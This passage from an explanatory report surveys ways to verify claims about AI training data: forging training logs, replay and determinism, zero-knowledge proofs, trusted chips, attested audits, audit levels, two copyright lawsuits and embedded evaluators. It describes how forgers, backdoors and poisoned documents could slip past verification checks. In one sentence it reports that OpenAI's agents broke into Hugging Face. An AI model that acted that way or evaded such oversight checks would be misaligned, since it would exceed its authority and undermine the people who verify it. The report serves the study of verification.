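They traced the weakness to two features of the scheme. It has to tolerate hardware noise, which nobody understands well enough to set the best tolerance, and it chooses which updates to replay by a predictable rule, which lets a forger influence what the verifier looks at. They concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better theory of how deep learning finds its weights, and suggested commitments as a promising direction. Choi and colleagues took this approach with their seed. They report that their checks handle every published attack on the earlier scheme that works at scale, but a new attack could still defeat them.

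*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) applied forgery to a dispute over a single training item. If someone uses membership inference to show that a developer trained on a certain photograph, the developer can answer with a log that replaces it with other photographs and produces almost the same weights. Kong and colleagues reported valid logs for at least 98.8% of the training items in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They couldn't produce them for outliers, items unlike the rest of the training data. A distinctive novel may be closer to an outlier than to a typical handwritten digit, so these percentages may not apply to books.

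In the 2024 paper *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, researchers at IBM and Trinity College Dublin questioned whether such logs would fool a verifier who allowed no more error than hardware noise causes in an honest rerun. They trained four kinds of small model on text, images and tables, recalculated each step ten times to measure this noise, and compared it with the errors from published forgery methods.

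When the forger had to replace every item in a batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than the noise in two common number formats. In bfloat16, a less precise format that saves memory, they were still about 100 times larger. Replacing one item in a batch of 100 was much easier, and the errors in bfloat16 were about as large as the noise or ten times larger. The results varied widely with the item and the stage of training. This is a problem for the forger because they have to replace the item every time the training program used it.

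The verifier can still set the tolerance too low or too high. For one small image model, recalculating the training steps produced noise of about $10^{-8}$ on the same type of chip and up to $10^{-6}$ on a different type. A tolerance of $10^{-8}$ would reject an honest developer who used different hardware from the verifier, but raising it to $10^{-6}$ would let a forger's errors be a hundred times larger.

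The 2024 results favour the verifier when a developer has a lot of data to hide. They are less reassuring if it is hiding a single work, particularly because developers of large models commonly train in low-precision formats, where the gap was smallest. The largest model in the study also had only 5.7 million weights. Choi and colleagues' seed would make such forgeries harder, since replacing even one item changes the order of all the others, but only if the developer used it from the start. The agency's maker can't add that protection now if it shuffled its data in the ordinary way.

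### Why two honest runs differ

Much of this trouble would disappear if repeating a training run honestly always produced exactly the same numbers. It often doesn't, because computers round, and the order in which they add numbers can then change the result. In arithmetic with three significant digits, $1000 + 4$ rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, $1000 + 8$ rounds to 1010. The graphics chips (GPUs) on which developers train models split long sums among thousands of small processors, and different chips split them differently. Some software also runs quick speed tests and picks whichever method is fastest at that moment. The resulting rounding differences are tiny, but they build up over many training steps.

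In the 2024 study, deterministic settings produced exactly the same numbers every time when the software and type of chip were the same. Results still differed between two types of chip. Some researchers would therefore require a replay to match exactly if the developer's original hardware and software are available.

Srivastava and colleagues found a way to get identical results from different chips. The trainer calculates with more digits than the final weights need and rounds the result after each operation. Two chips then usually get the same rounded number, except when a result falls so close to a rounding boundary that one rounds up and the other down. The trainer logs which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor follows the log. On three types of Nvidia chip, this method produced identical weights for a full training run of ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million weights,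 and for fine-tuning a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights.

The trainer's run took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the auditor's 1.3 to 1.7 times. The rounding log can also become very large. It took up about 18 megabytes for each GPT-2 training step of only 512 tokens. If the log grew in proportion to the text, a run like Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, with 8.8 billion tokens, would need around 300 terabytes. The auditor used at most about 25 log entries per step on average, almost none of the total, so better methods might shrink the log considerably.

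Exact replay would make it possible to detect a library of pirated books spread thinly across a training run. With no noise to tolerate, the verifier could detect even a single undeclared page, which would almost certainly change the weights at the next checkpoint and therefore their hash. If the developer had mixed pirated books into every segment, the verifier would have to replay only one. A developer who hid a few books in one segment could still escape detection, because exact replay makes each check more sensitive but doesn't make the verifier more likely to choose the right segment.

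### Settling a disagreement

An auditor can avoid relying on luck by repeating the whole run. If the final weights don't match, the auditor still has to convince a third party that the developer is at fault, and a judge can't train the model a third time. Srivastava and colleagues solve this with a binary search. Both sides hash every checkpoint into a Merkle tree, and proceed as follows:

1. They compare the roots. If these match, all the checkpoints match and there is no dispute.
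2. If the roots differ, they compare the checkpoint halfway through the run. If it matches, the first difference must be in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first half.
3. They keep halving the remaining stretch until they find two neighbouring checkpoints where the earlier one matches and the later one doesn't.
4. The judge repeats only the training between those two and sees who was wrong.

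With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. A developer who refuses to reveal a hash in time loses the dispute, and the judge can also penalise an auditor who raised a false alarm.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reduces the judge's work further. A customer gives the same job to two or more providers, and if their results differ, a judge with little computing power decides which is right. The customer gets the right result as long as at least one provider is honest, but nobody notices if all of them cheat in the same way. Several of the researchers work for Gensyn, a company that organises training on networks of computers whose owners may not be trustworthy, so they have a commercial interest in the method.

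Instead of a strict binary search, Arun and colleagues have the providers send the hashes of fewer than 100 checkpoints at once, and the referee finds the first difference. The providers then retrain that stretch with more closely spaced checkpoints. The process repeats until they reach a single training step. With 20 checkpoints in each round, the providers redo $\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{400}+\cdots$, or a little over 5%, of the original training. Finally, they compare hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation within that step. The referee then has to repeat at most one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

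These methods suit a customer who hires someone else to train a model. To use them, the agency would need a second company to repeat the maker's entire training run with the maker's data, at the full cost of training. A regulator might order this for an important model, but the expense would be hard to justify for software that drafts letters.

### What determinism costs

Arun and colleagues make different chips agree by fixing the order of every sum, so they need no rounding log. They object that Srivastava and colleagues assume, without a guarantee, that all the errors stay within the extra digits. But fixing the order leaves some of a chip's processors idle, which slows training. Training Llama-1B, a small version of Meta's open model, took 67% longer on a powerful Nvidia chip and 374% longer on a weaker one. Fine-tuning an eight-billion-weight version took 126% longer. The software worked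 only on a single chip and in a 32-bit number format, whereas developers train large models on thousands of chips and usually use formats with fewer bits.

In 2026, verification researchers disagreed about how much of this overhead is avoidable. Optimists pointed to DeepSeek, which reportedly found the overhead minimal, and to the American company Thinking Machines, which reportedly put it at 5%. Others called these figures promising but suspected that the overhead could be higher on the largest companies' systems, or rise as those systems change.

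Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argued that a verifier may need no special settings. The rounding on a chip follows rules, so someone with enough information about the original calculation can repeat it exactly. Cankaya did this without the same hardware, using software that imitates several types of Nvidia chip. The work covers *inference*, which means using a finished model to produce answers. Training involves additional calculations, often spread over many more chips, so the method may not work there.

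Part of the disagreement probably comes from comparing different tasks. Getting the same result twice on one type of chip can add little overhead, while getting it on any chip is much harder. A verifier who can borrow the developer's type of hardware may therefore face far less overhead than Arun and colleagues' figures suggest. If that hardware is too expensive or the developer designed it in-house, Choi and colleagues suggest that the verifier ask the developer to retrain a chosen segment, saving checkpoints more often, until the pieces between checkpoints are small enough for the verifier to repeat.

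### What replay leaves out

Backdoors are hard to catch by replaying training with a tolerance for noise. The effect of a few hundred poisoned documents, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, or of a very small direct change to the weights could fall within that tolerance. Choi and colleagues warn that someone could combine several kinds of tampering, or misreport the training settings, in ways that their separate checks would miss.

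Choi and colleagues also exclude reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Their method can handle datasets that arrive in large batches, with a new seed for each, but in reinforcement learning the data doesn't exist until the model writes it, so the developer can't calculate a seed from it in advance. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to teach models to reason and use tools, so a verifier could confirm the early stages of such a model's training and still have to trust the developer's account of the rest.

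Developers are also likely to object because the verifier needs the training data, weights and code, which a company least wants a competitor or a court to see. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the checks on a disconnected computer cluster that both sides trust. The developer would give the verifier only hashes of the files beforehand, then bring the full files to the cluster. Zero-knowledge proofs could let the verifier do the checks without seeing the files, but they would take much more computation.

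The maker of the agency's model probably wouldn't open its files to a single customer, but it might let one auditor replay part of the training run on behalf of all its customers. Before paying for that, the agency should ask whether the maker still has the checkpoints, a record of the data's order and the exact software.

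## Proving a training run with cryptography or trusted hardware

An AI developer that won't let even an auditor see its files could use cryptography to prove facts about the training run without revealing the data. Or it could train the model on a chip that signs a statement of what the chip ran. Cryptographic proofs still require far too much computation for a full training run. Using trusted chips adds much less, but the verifier has to trust the company that made them.

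### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It has to meet three conditions:

- *Completeness*: an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement.
- *Soundness*: a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false statement.
- *Zero knowledge*: the verifier learns only that the statement is true. Formally, someone without the secret data could have produced messages that look the same to the verifier, so the messages can't give the data away.

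For training, the statement might be: "I know a set of texts with this hash, and training the committed starting weights on them by these rules produces weights with that hash." The verifier sees the hashes and the proof, but not the texts or the weights.

It isn't obvious how anyone could check a long calculation without repeating it. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and there is a shortcut for checking a multiplication. Suppose the developer claims that $AB = C$, where

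$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The verifier picks a random list of numbers, say $r = (1, 2)$. Multiplying $B$ by $r$ gives $(17, 23)$, and multiplying $A$ by that gives $(63, 143)$. Multiplying $C$ by $r$ also gives $(63, 143)$, so the claim passes. If the developer had written 51 instead of 50 in $C$, the last number would have been 145 and the claim would have failed. For tables with 16,384 rows and columns, the full calculation takes about 4.4 trillion multiplications and the check about 800 million.

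The developer has to fix $C$ before it learns $r$, or it could choose wrong numbers that pass. This simple check isn't zero-knowledge, because the verifier sees the tables. Proof systems for AI use related methods in which the developer commits to hidden tables and then proves that their numbers pass the test.

### Proving one training step

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, built such a system for LoRA, the form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on, and later renamed it VeriLoRA. The developer proves three parts of each training step:

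1. *Prediction.* The developer ran the batch through the model, and each layer's output follows from its input and the committed weights.
2. *Gradients.* Working backwards through the layers, the developer correctly calculated how a small change to each number in the add-on would affect the loss.
3. *Update.* It changed each of those numbers by the declared rule, $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta g_t$, where $g_t$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is the size of the training step.

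For operations other than addition and multiplication, such as exponentials, the system uses public tables that list each allowed input with its output. The developer proves that every hidden input-output pair appears in the table, without revealing which pair it is.

Liao and colleagues measured the cost on a single Nvidia A100 chip, with one text in the batch:

| Model | Proving | Making the commitments | Checking | Size of the commitments |
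|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion weights | 122 seconds | 156 seconds | 1.9 seconds | 136 megabytes |
| OPT, 13 billion weights | 249 seconds | 554 seconds | 3.7 seconds | 233 megabytes |

If the agency's maker fine-tuned the larger model on 10,000 sample letters, one at a time, producing the proofs and commitments would take about 93 days on one such chip. The agency would need about ten hours to check them. Using more chips would shorten the wait but not reduce the total work.

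The agency also needs to know that each batch came from the declared dataset. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proves this too. Before training, the developer publishes the root of a Merkle tree that covers each text together with its source, licence and processing. At every step, the developer proves that the batch came from this tree, and can do so without revealing which texts were used. The developer can also prove that the training kept to quotas, such as a limit of 5% on medical texts. The system combines the proofs for all the steps into a single proof of about 4 to 6 megabytes.

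Akgül and colleagues report that proving a step took 16.8 seconds for a small add-on and 31.2 seconds for one twice the size, and that checking the final proof took less than 0.2 seconds. The fine-tuned models had 2–3% higher perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, than ordinary ones. The times can't be compared with VeriLoRA's, though they look much faster, because the paper doesn't identify the base model, its size or the particular proof system.

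The agency might ask for a quota of zero for texts without a known licence. The proof would show that the developer had used no text labelled that way, but the labels could be wrong. Longpre and colleagues found that licence labels on hosting sites were often incorrect.

Proving a full training run is much harder, because the developer has to prove updates to all the weights over a very large number of steps. Mauricio Baker and colleagues earlier estimated that the proof would take roughly 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. At that rate, proving a one-month run would take the same computers about 42,000 years.

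### A cheaper design for large training runs

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that this cost comes from the way existing systems work and isn't inherent in zero-knowledge proofs. In their design, the developer commits to the whole run but proves only small parts of it, which an auditor picks at random:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. The auditor picks some texts from the committed dataset, and the developer performs one training step on them and proves that it followed the procedure.
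2. During training, the chips hash six tables of intermediate numbers in every layer at every step. The developer publishes these hashes in a chain, so that it can't change an earlier one later.
3. Meanwhile, a device that belongs to the auditor records hashes of the data passing through the cables between the developer's machines.
4. The auditor challenges the developer on a random step and random entries in its tables. The developer reloads the weights it stored for that step, repeats the calculation, and proves that the requested entries match the earlier hashes and follow from the committed data and weights. If the entries travelled between machines, they also have to match the auditor's record.

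The network device matters because all the other hashes come from the developer, which could invent a consistent set for a calculation that never happened. A weaker version uses the developer's own network cards, with software that signs what it observes. This would be easier to install, but a capable attacker might tamper with the cards.

The design takes less computation because ordinary chips repeat the calculation and the proof covers only the sampled entries. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving this way takes about 100,000 times less computation than repeating the whole calculation inside the proof system.

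Earlier systems prove a version of the calculation in exact whole-number arithmetic, but the chips round after each operation, so the proof is about a slightly different calculation. Rounding also breaks the shortcut with random numbers, because $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ add numbers in different orders and can round differently even if $C$ is correct. The new design avoids both problems by checking each sampled entry directly, using the chip's own rounding rules.

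The auditor would sample 4,605 entries from a table. If at least 1% of the entries were wrong, the probability of missing all of them would be at most $0.99^{4605}$, or about $10^{-20}$. An undeclared book would probably change far more than 1% of the gradients in the training step that used it, so an auditor who challenged that step would very likely catch it. But if the developer had altered only one number in a table of 2,048 by 16,384 entries, the auditor would have about a 0.014% chance of sampling it.

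The developer could also commit in advance to limits, such as a maximum amount of computation or a maximum share of training texts that a public classifier flags. Proofs during the run would then show whether the developer had kept to these limits, though the proofs about texts would rely on a sample. The agency could use this method to limit suspected pirated books in the training data, if someone had a good classifier for them.

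### Estimates and open problems

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B.

| Part of the design | Added cost | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Making the results exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Tests on a model with 7 billion weights, using eight chips |
| Hashing the intermediate numbers | 0.5–1.5% | Expected performance of an optimised program |
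| Storing weights for recent steps | Less than 0.1% | 81 terabytes for the last 100 steps |

Nobody has measured the whole system at any scale. The estimate also leaves out the overhead of splitting individual layers across several chips. Settings that make this kind of training repeatable currently slow communication between chips by 64–89%, and a proposed fix still needs a custom program.

The proofs require additional computation. The paper's figures imply that proving one sampled step of the 405-billion-weight model would take about 1,000 chips around seven hours. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a mix of smaller and larger challenges to use a fraction of a percent of the training budget, so the auditor could fully check only a small share of the steps.

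They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years, compared with six to ten for chips designed specifically for verification. The three-year estimate depends on progress on 13 open problems they list. The riskiest is proving the backward calculation of gradients in the number formats that chips use. Nobody has done this for a full language model, and they want a demonstration on a model with at least a million weights. If it is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

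It is also hard to work out which bytes on the network correspond to which numbers in the model, because this changes with the software and its settings. Hardware faults might cause 100 to 1,000 undetected calculation errors in a run of this size, and a dishonest developer could try to pass off deliberate changes as faults.

The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only some parts of the network. Many leading models use both. The design also doesn't cover training across several data centres, and the auditor's device can't observe traffic between chips inside the same machine. Given these gaps, 36 months seems optimistic for a system that could check the whole training of a leading model. The proposal is still useful because it breaks the problem into parts that researchers can test separately.

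### Chips that sign what they ran

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a processor. Programs can run there without the computer's owner or operating system being able to read or change their memory. The chip can then produce an attestation:

1. It hashes the program and its settings as they load. This hash is the *measurement*.
2. The program runs and hashes its inputs and results.
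3. The chip signs the measurement and these hashes with a secret key that software can't extract.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the measurement with the hash of a program that it has inspected or that someone it trusts has approved.

The verifier has to trust the manufacturer to have built the chip correctly and kept false keys out of circulation, but doesn't have to trust the developer's other software. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see this reliance on the manufacturer as a serious weakness for international agreements, because only a few companies make such chips and a government may not trust a foreign supplier.

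*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) used Intel's version of this technology to sign statements about datasets and models. One protected program measures a property of a dataset, such as the ratio of men to women, and the chip signs the result together with the dataset's hash. Another trains a model, and the chip signs the hashes of the dataset, the training settings and the finished weights. A verifier can link the two statements because they contain the same dataset hash.

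The agency's maker could use the same method to check for pirated books. A protected program would compare the corpus with a catalogue of known titles, and the chip would sign the result. A second attestation would show that the maker trained the model on that exact corpus. Together, the two attestations would support the claim that the model was not trained on those books, and no one outside the company would need to see the corpus. The result would depend on how complete the catalogue is and how accurately the program finds matches.

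The models in the *Laminator* experiments were tiny by current standards, with at most 14.7 million weights. Training a large language model would require protected graphics chips that can work together. Nvidia's H100 chip has a protected mode, but according to a June 2025 paper on attested audits, this mode did not support using several chips at once.

### Attested audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies attestation to testing a finished model. The developer encrypts its weights, the auditor encrypts its test questions, and both send their files to a protected program, so neither side sees the other's files. The program runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to the score.

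When a customer later sends a question to the web service, another protected program checks that the model's hash matches the audited one. The chip signs a statement linking that model to the question and its answer. This would prevent the post-audit switch that Aguirre and Millet describe, even if the customer never receives the weights.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the method on Amazon's cloud service with a compressed, eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. The protected system ran on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an unprotected graphics chip. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues think that a system with protected graphics chips might cost only about five times as much as ordinary use.

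Compression also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. Schnabl and colleagues propose letting a developer audit a compressed model and sell the full one, with a signed statement that the compressed model was made from the full one. That statement would not show that the two models behave alike, so the agency should ask for an audit of the version it will use.

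In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that weakened the guarantees of several of these systems. Intel and AMD replied that their protections are not designed to resist such attacks. The attacks still matter to a verifier if the developer owns the computers, because the party being checked then has physical access to them. The agency would have better evidence if an independent cloud company ran the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on several makers' chips. Faking a result would then require breaking all of them, but breaking any one could expose the weights or the test questions.

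### What a valid proof leaves open

A zero-knowledge proof or an attestation can show that a declared calculation ran on committed files, but not that the files were lawful, truthful or harmless. If Adobe had trained SlimLM in a protected environment, the chip could have signed the hash of SlimPajama whether or not the dataset contained Books3. A chip could also sign the hash of a dataset with 250 poisoned documents. *Laminator* therefore relies on trusted outside organisations to certify where data came from, and someone at those organisations still has to investigate it.

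Cryptography can help if the verifier knows which data to look for. In *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, Sharma (2026) considers a bank that suspects another company of training a model on stolen customer records. The bank might break privacy law by revealing the records to prove its case. In Sharma's protocol, the bank publishes a commitment to its records and the company publishes one to its training data. The company then proves each training step, and an auditor can learn how much the two sets overlap without seeing the contents of either.

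Sharma tested this on a dataset of credit card customers, with at most 23 facts about each person. Proving a step took about three seconds, but the method works only for linear and logistic regression, which are far simpler than language models. It also commits to the training data in two forms without proving that both contain the same data. A dishonest company might therefore train on one set of records and submit another for comparison. The comparison looks for identical records, so the same approach would miss a pirated novel with different formatting.

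A proof about one training run also cannot show that no other run took place. This may not matter to the agency if the proven run started from random weights and the weights the agency receives match the hash of the run's final weights, since any further training would change the hash. But the maker could have trained another model on pirated books and used it to write texts for the declared corpus. It could also have committed to starting weights that it had already trained on the books.

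A foreign government enforcing a limit on AI training would have a harder problem, because it would need to know about every large run, including any on computers without an auditor's network device or signing chips. To find those runs, it would need access to the developer's premises, records and staff.

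## Auditing the developer from the inside

An *audit* is an examination by someone other than the developer who has access to material the public cannot see. An auditor can check the developer's files, records and statements from staff against each other. If the maker of the agency's model declares that its training corpus contains no pirated books, but a download log lists a pirate library, the auditor can ask the engineer who ran the download what happened to the files.

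### What an auditor can ask for

Auditors usually start with public documents and the developer's written answers to questions. Both come from the developer, so they mainly help auditors decide what to check. Records that staff made while they worked are better evidence, because people who write a download log or a message to a colleague are seldom thinking about an audit. Interviews help auditors find these records and learn where practice differed from policy. If auditors have access to the training data, they can search it for particular works. Access to the weights lets them test the model for traces of its training data and check that customers are getting the same model.

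One file and a log showing that the training program read it can settle an inclusion claim. For an exclusion claim, the auditor also has to look for training that the logs leave out. She can do this through *compute accounting*, comparing the computing power a developer had with the work it recorded. Suppose the records account for 97% of the computing on a developer's chips. Any unrecorded training must then fit into the other 3%, but training on the pirated library from the earlier examples would need only about 0.3% of a large run's computing.

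*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the most advanced developers. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as Apollo Research, Transluce and METR, so they may benefit if demand for audits grows. The levels still give a buyer a good way to ask how much an auditor saw. They concern safety and security, not copyright, but the same access would help an auditor check claims about training data. The last column below applies the levels to those claims.

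| Level and duration | Evidence about training | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited: weeks to a few months | Signed statements about the training process, interviews with key staff, access to several versions of the model through a web interface | An inclusion claim, if the model reproduces the text |
| 2, moderate: months at least | Samples of training logs, records of computing use, subsets of the training data, interviews across departments | An inclusion claim, if the text is in the sample; process claims about the parts examined; whether customers get the audited model |
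| 3, high: several years | The training data, all models' weights, logs with cryptographic provenance, internal messages on safety and security, authority to examine anything | An exclusion claim about a named collection; most process claims; the broad exclusion claim, unless the developer is a sophisticated cheat |
| 4, very high: continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, hardware tests, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | The broad exclusion claim, even against a determined cheat |

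A level 1 auditor accepts most of the developer's statements without checking them. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor who reports that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The agency would learn little more from a similar report on pirated books than it could from its own tests.

At level 2, auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They can catch carelessness and cherry-picking by the company, but can still miss undisclosed training runs, long-running concealment and problems outside the sample.

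Who chooses the sample therefore matters a great deal. Suppose that 1% of a developer's files contain pirated books and the developer knows which ones. If the developer chooses the files, the sample will look clean whether or not the exclusion claim is true, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the auditor draws 300 files at random, she will get a clean sample only about 5% of the time, so a clean result has a ratio of about 0.05. An agency that had put the odds of a false claim at one to four would then lower them to about one to 80. The calculation assumes that the files she draws from are the ones the developer trained on.

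Levels 3 and 4 are mostly plans. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. Both levels rely on methods such as proof-of-training and hardware attestation, which nobody has yet applied to the whole training run of a leading model.

The paper estimates that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, though it describes these figures as very uncertain. The developer normally pays, so an auditor who wants its business next year has a reason to be lenient. Even an unpaid auditor may worry about losing access. The paper proposes that payment should never depend on the findings, that lead auditors should hold no shares in the company, and that audit firms should avoid depending on one client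 for much of their income. Financial auditors often limit each client to 10% or 15% of annual fees, which may be hard to do in a field with so few large clients. At level 3, someone other than the developer would have to pay.

Developers may object that such access would expose their secrets. Companies already show sensitive files to financial auditors and prospective buyers, often by letting a small team read them on the premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI. They also suggest that if a developer still refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can. The agency could do the same if the developer refused to let anyone search the corpus.

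Audits also go out of date. An auditor can confirm that the developer supplied the examined model in June, but not that it will do so in December, so no audit can fully settle a claim about the developer's conduct. Brundage and colleagues propose listing the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version, and automatically withdrawing the finding when one of them changes.

### What two lawsuits revealed about books

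A court can compel a developer to give access that it would never offer a customer. During *discovery*, a stage of a US lawsuit, each side has to hand over relevant documents, and its staff may have to answer questions under oath. Two copyright cases in California show that this can reveal much more than a developer's public description of its data.

In its 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic described its training data as a proprietary mix of publicly available information from the internet, non-public data from third parties, data from labelling services and contractors, and data that it generated itself. The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued the company that August.

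In his June 2025 order in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup described what discovery had revealed. In early 2021 an Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3, and that June he downloaded at least five million copies of books from the pirate library LibGen. In 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. It kept these copies in a central library and drew on them to assemble training data. The order also records that Anthropic, for legal reasons, became less keen to train on pirated books but kept the files. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages.

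Alsup judged how Anthropic acquired the books separately from how it used them. He ruled that training on the authors' books was *fair use*, an exception in US copyright law that permits some copying without permission. He also accepted Anthropic's scanning of books it had bought. But he ruled that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use, and ordered a trial over those copies.

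The parties settled before that trial. Without admitting liability, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 482,000 works, or roughly $3,000 each, and to destroy the pirated files. The court gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. The settlement covered far fewer works than the seven million downloaded copies because many were duplicates or failed to meet conditions such as timely US copyright registration. Alsup had left Books3 out of the class action, partly because its records made the works hard to identify. Poor provenance records can thus make it harder for authors to claim compensation and for buyers to check a dataset.

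Meta was more open at first. Its 2023 paper on the first LLaMA model named Books3 as a source, and Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and another author used that disclosure when they sued the company that July. For Llama 3, Meta said only that the data came from "publicly available sources". A developer that saw the lawsuit would have had a strong reason to name fewer datasets.

Discovery in *Kadrey v. Meta* showed that, besides using Books3, Meta had downloaded books from LibGen and later used a file-sharing system to collect pirated books through a site called Anna's Archive. The authors' lawyers put the total at more than 80 terabytes. Internal documents indicated that staff had raised the use of LibGen with Mark Zuckerberg before the team received approval. In one message, an engineer said that downloading pirated files on a company laptop didn't feel right.

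Tests on the finished models would not have revealed this. When experts in the case tried to make Llama reproduce the authors' books, they got no more than about 50 words from any one book. Cooper and colleagues later had similar trouble extracting one of Kadrey's novels.

In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the claim that training had infringed the authors' copyrights, because the 13 authors then in the case had failed to provide adequate evidence of harm to the market for their books. He said the ruling didn't make Meta's training lawful in general. He also disagreed with Alsup's decision to treat the downloads separately from training, saying the court had to consider them in light of their purpose, which was training. File-sharing systems often upload files while downloading them, and he left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books this way.

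When a court rules that a developer's training was lawful, the agency can't infer that the developer acquired its books legitimately. Anthropic won on training and still agreed to pay $1.5 billion over how it had acquired and kept copies. The agency also can't infer from pirated files alone that a court would find the training unlawful. Meta won on training even though discovery had shown that it used pirate libraries.

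Both companies' general descriptions could have been literally true, since anyone with an internet connection can reach a pirate library. If the agency's maker describes its training data as "publicly available", the agency should ask whether that includes pirate libraries.

Discovery is slow and expensive, and it covers only material relevant to the dispute. Much of the material produced stays under seal, and a settlement can end the process early. In January 2025 Chhabria rejected Meta's request to keep parts of some documents secret, and wrote that the company was trying to avoid bad publicity, not to protect business information from competitors.

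### Evaluators inside the leading companies

Outside evaluators used to concentrate on testing models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence on claims about what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. Some evaluators had more access. For a review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR received unredacted internal material and written answers, and interviewed key employees.

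In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside the developer. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he said that evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessment.

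On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published their terms for such arrangements in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for at least the following:

- *Independence*: evaluators control what they write, have no other significant business with the developer, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
- *Different views*: each developer hosts several organisations and lets them report disagreements.
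- *Openness*: evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only within a time limit.
- *Protection*: evaluators don't face lawsuits or lose their funding because of unflattering conclusions.
- *Access*: evaluators see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and can talk to staff one to one.

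Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic was developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR is in the top tier, which has similar publication rights and access much like that of Anthropic's own risk teams. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, started in the lowest tier.

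The published list of what METR can't see covers customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. The list doesn't mention training data, so METR may be able to examine some of it, but METR's task is to assess risk, not to trace the sources of books. Excluding privileged material would limit an audit for pirated books, because a lawyer's advice on whether to use a pirate library would often be privileged.

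### What evaluators may publish

Anthropic had already been working with METR on a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. That assessment shows how useful such access can be and how little of the evidence may reach the public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis.

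METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was able to disclose the redactions, and the report includes a table describing the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

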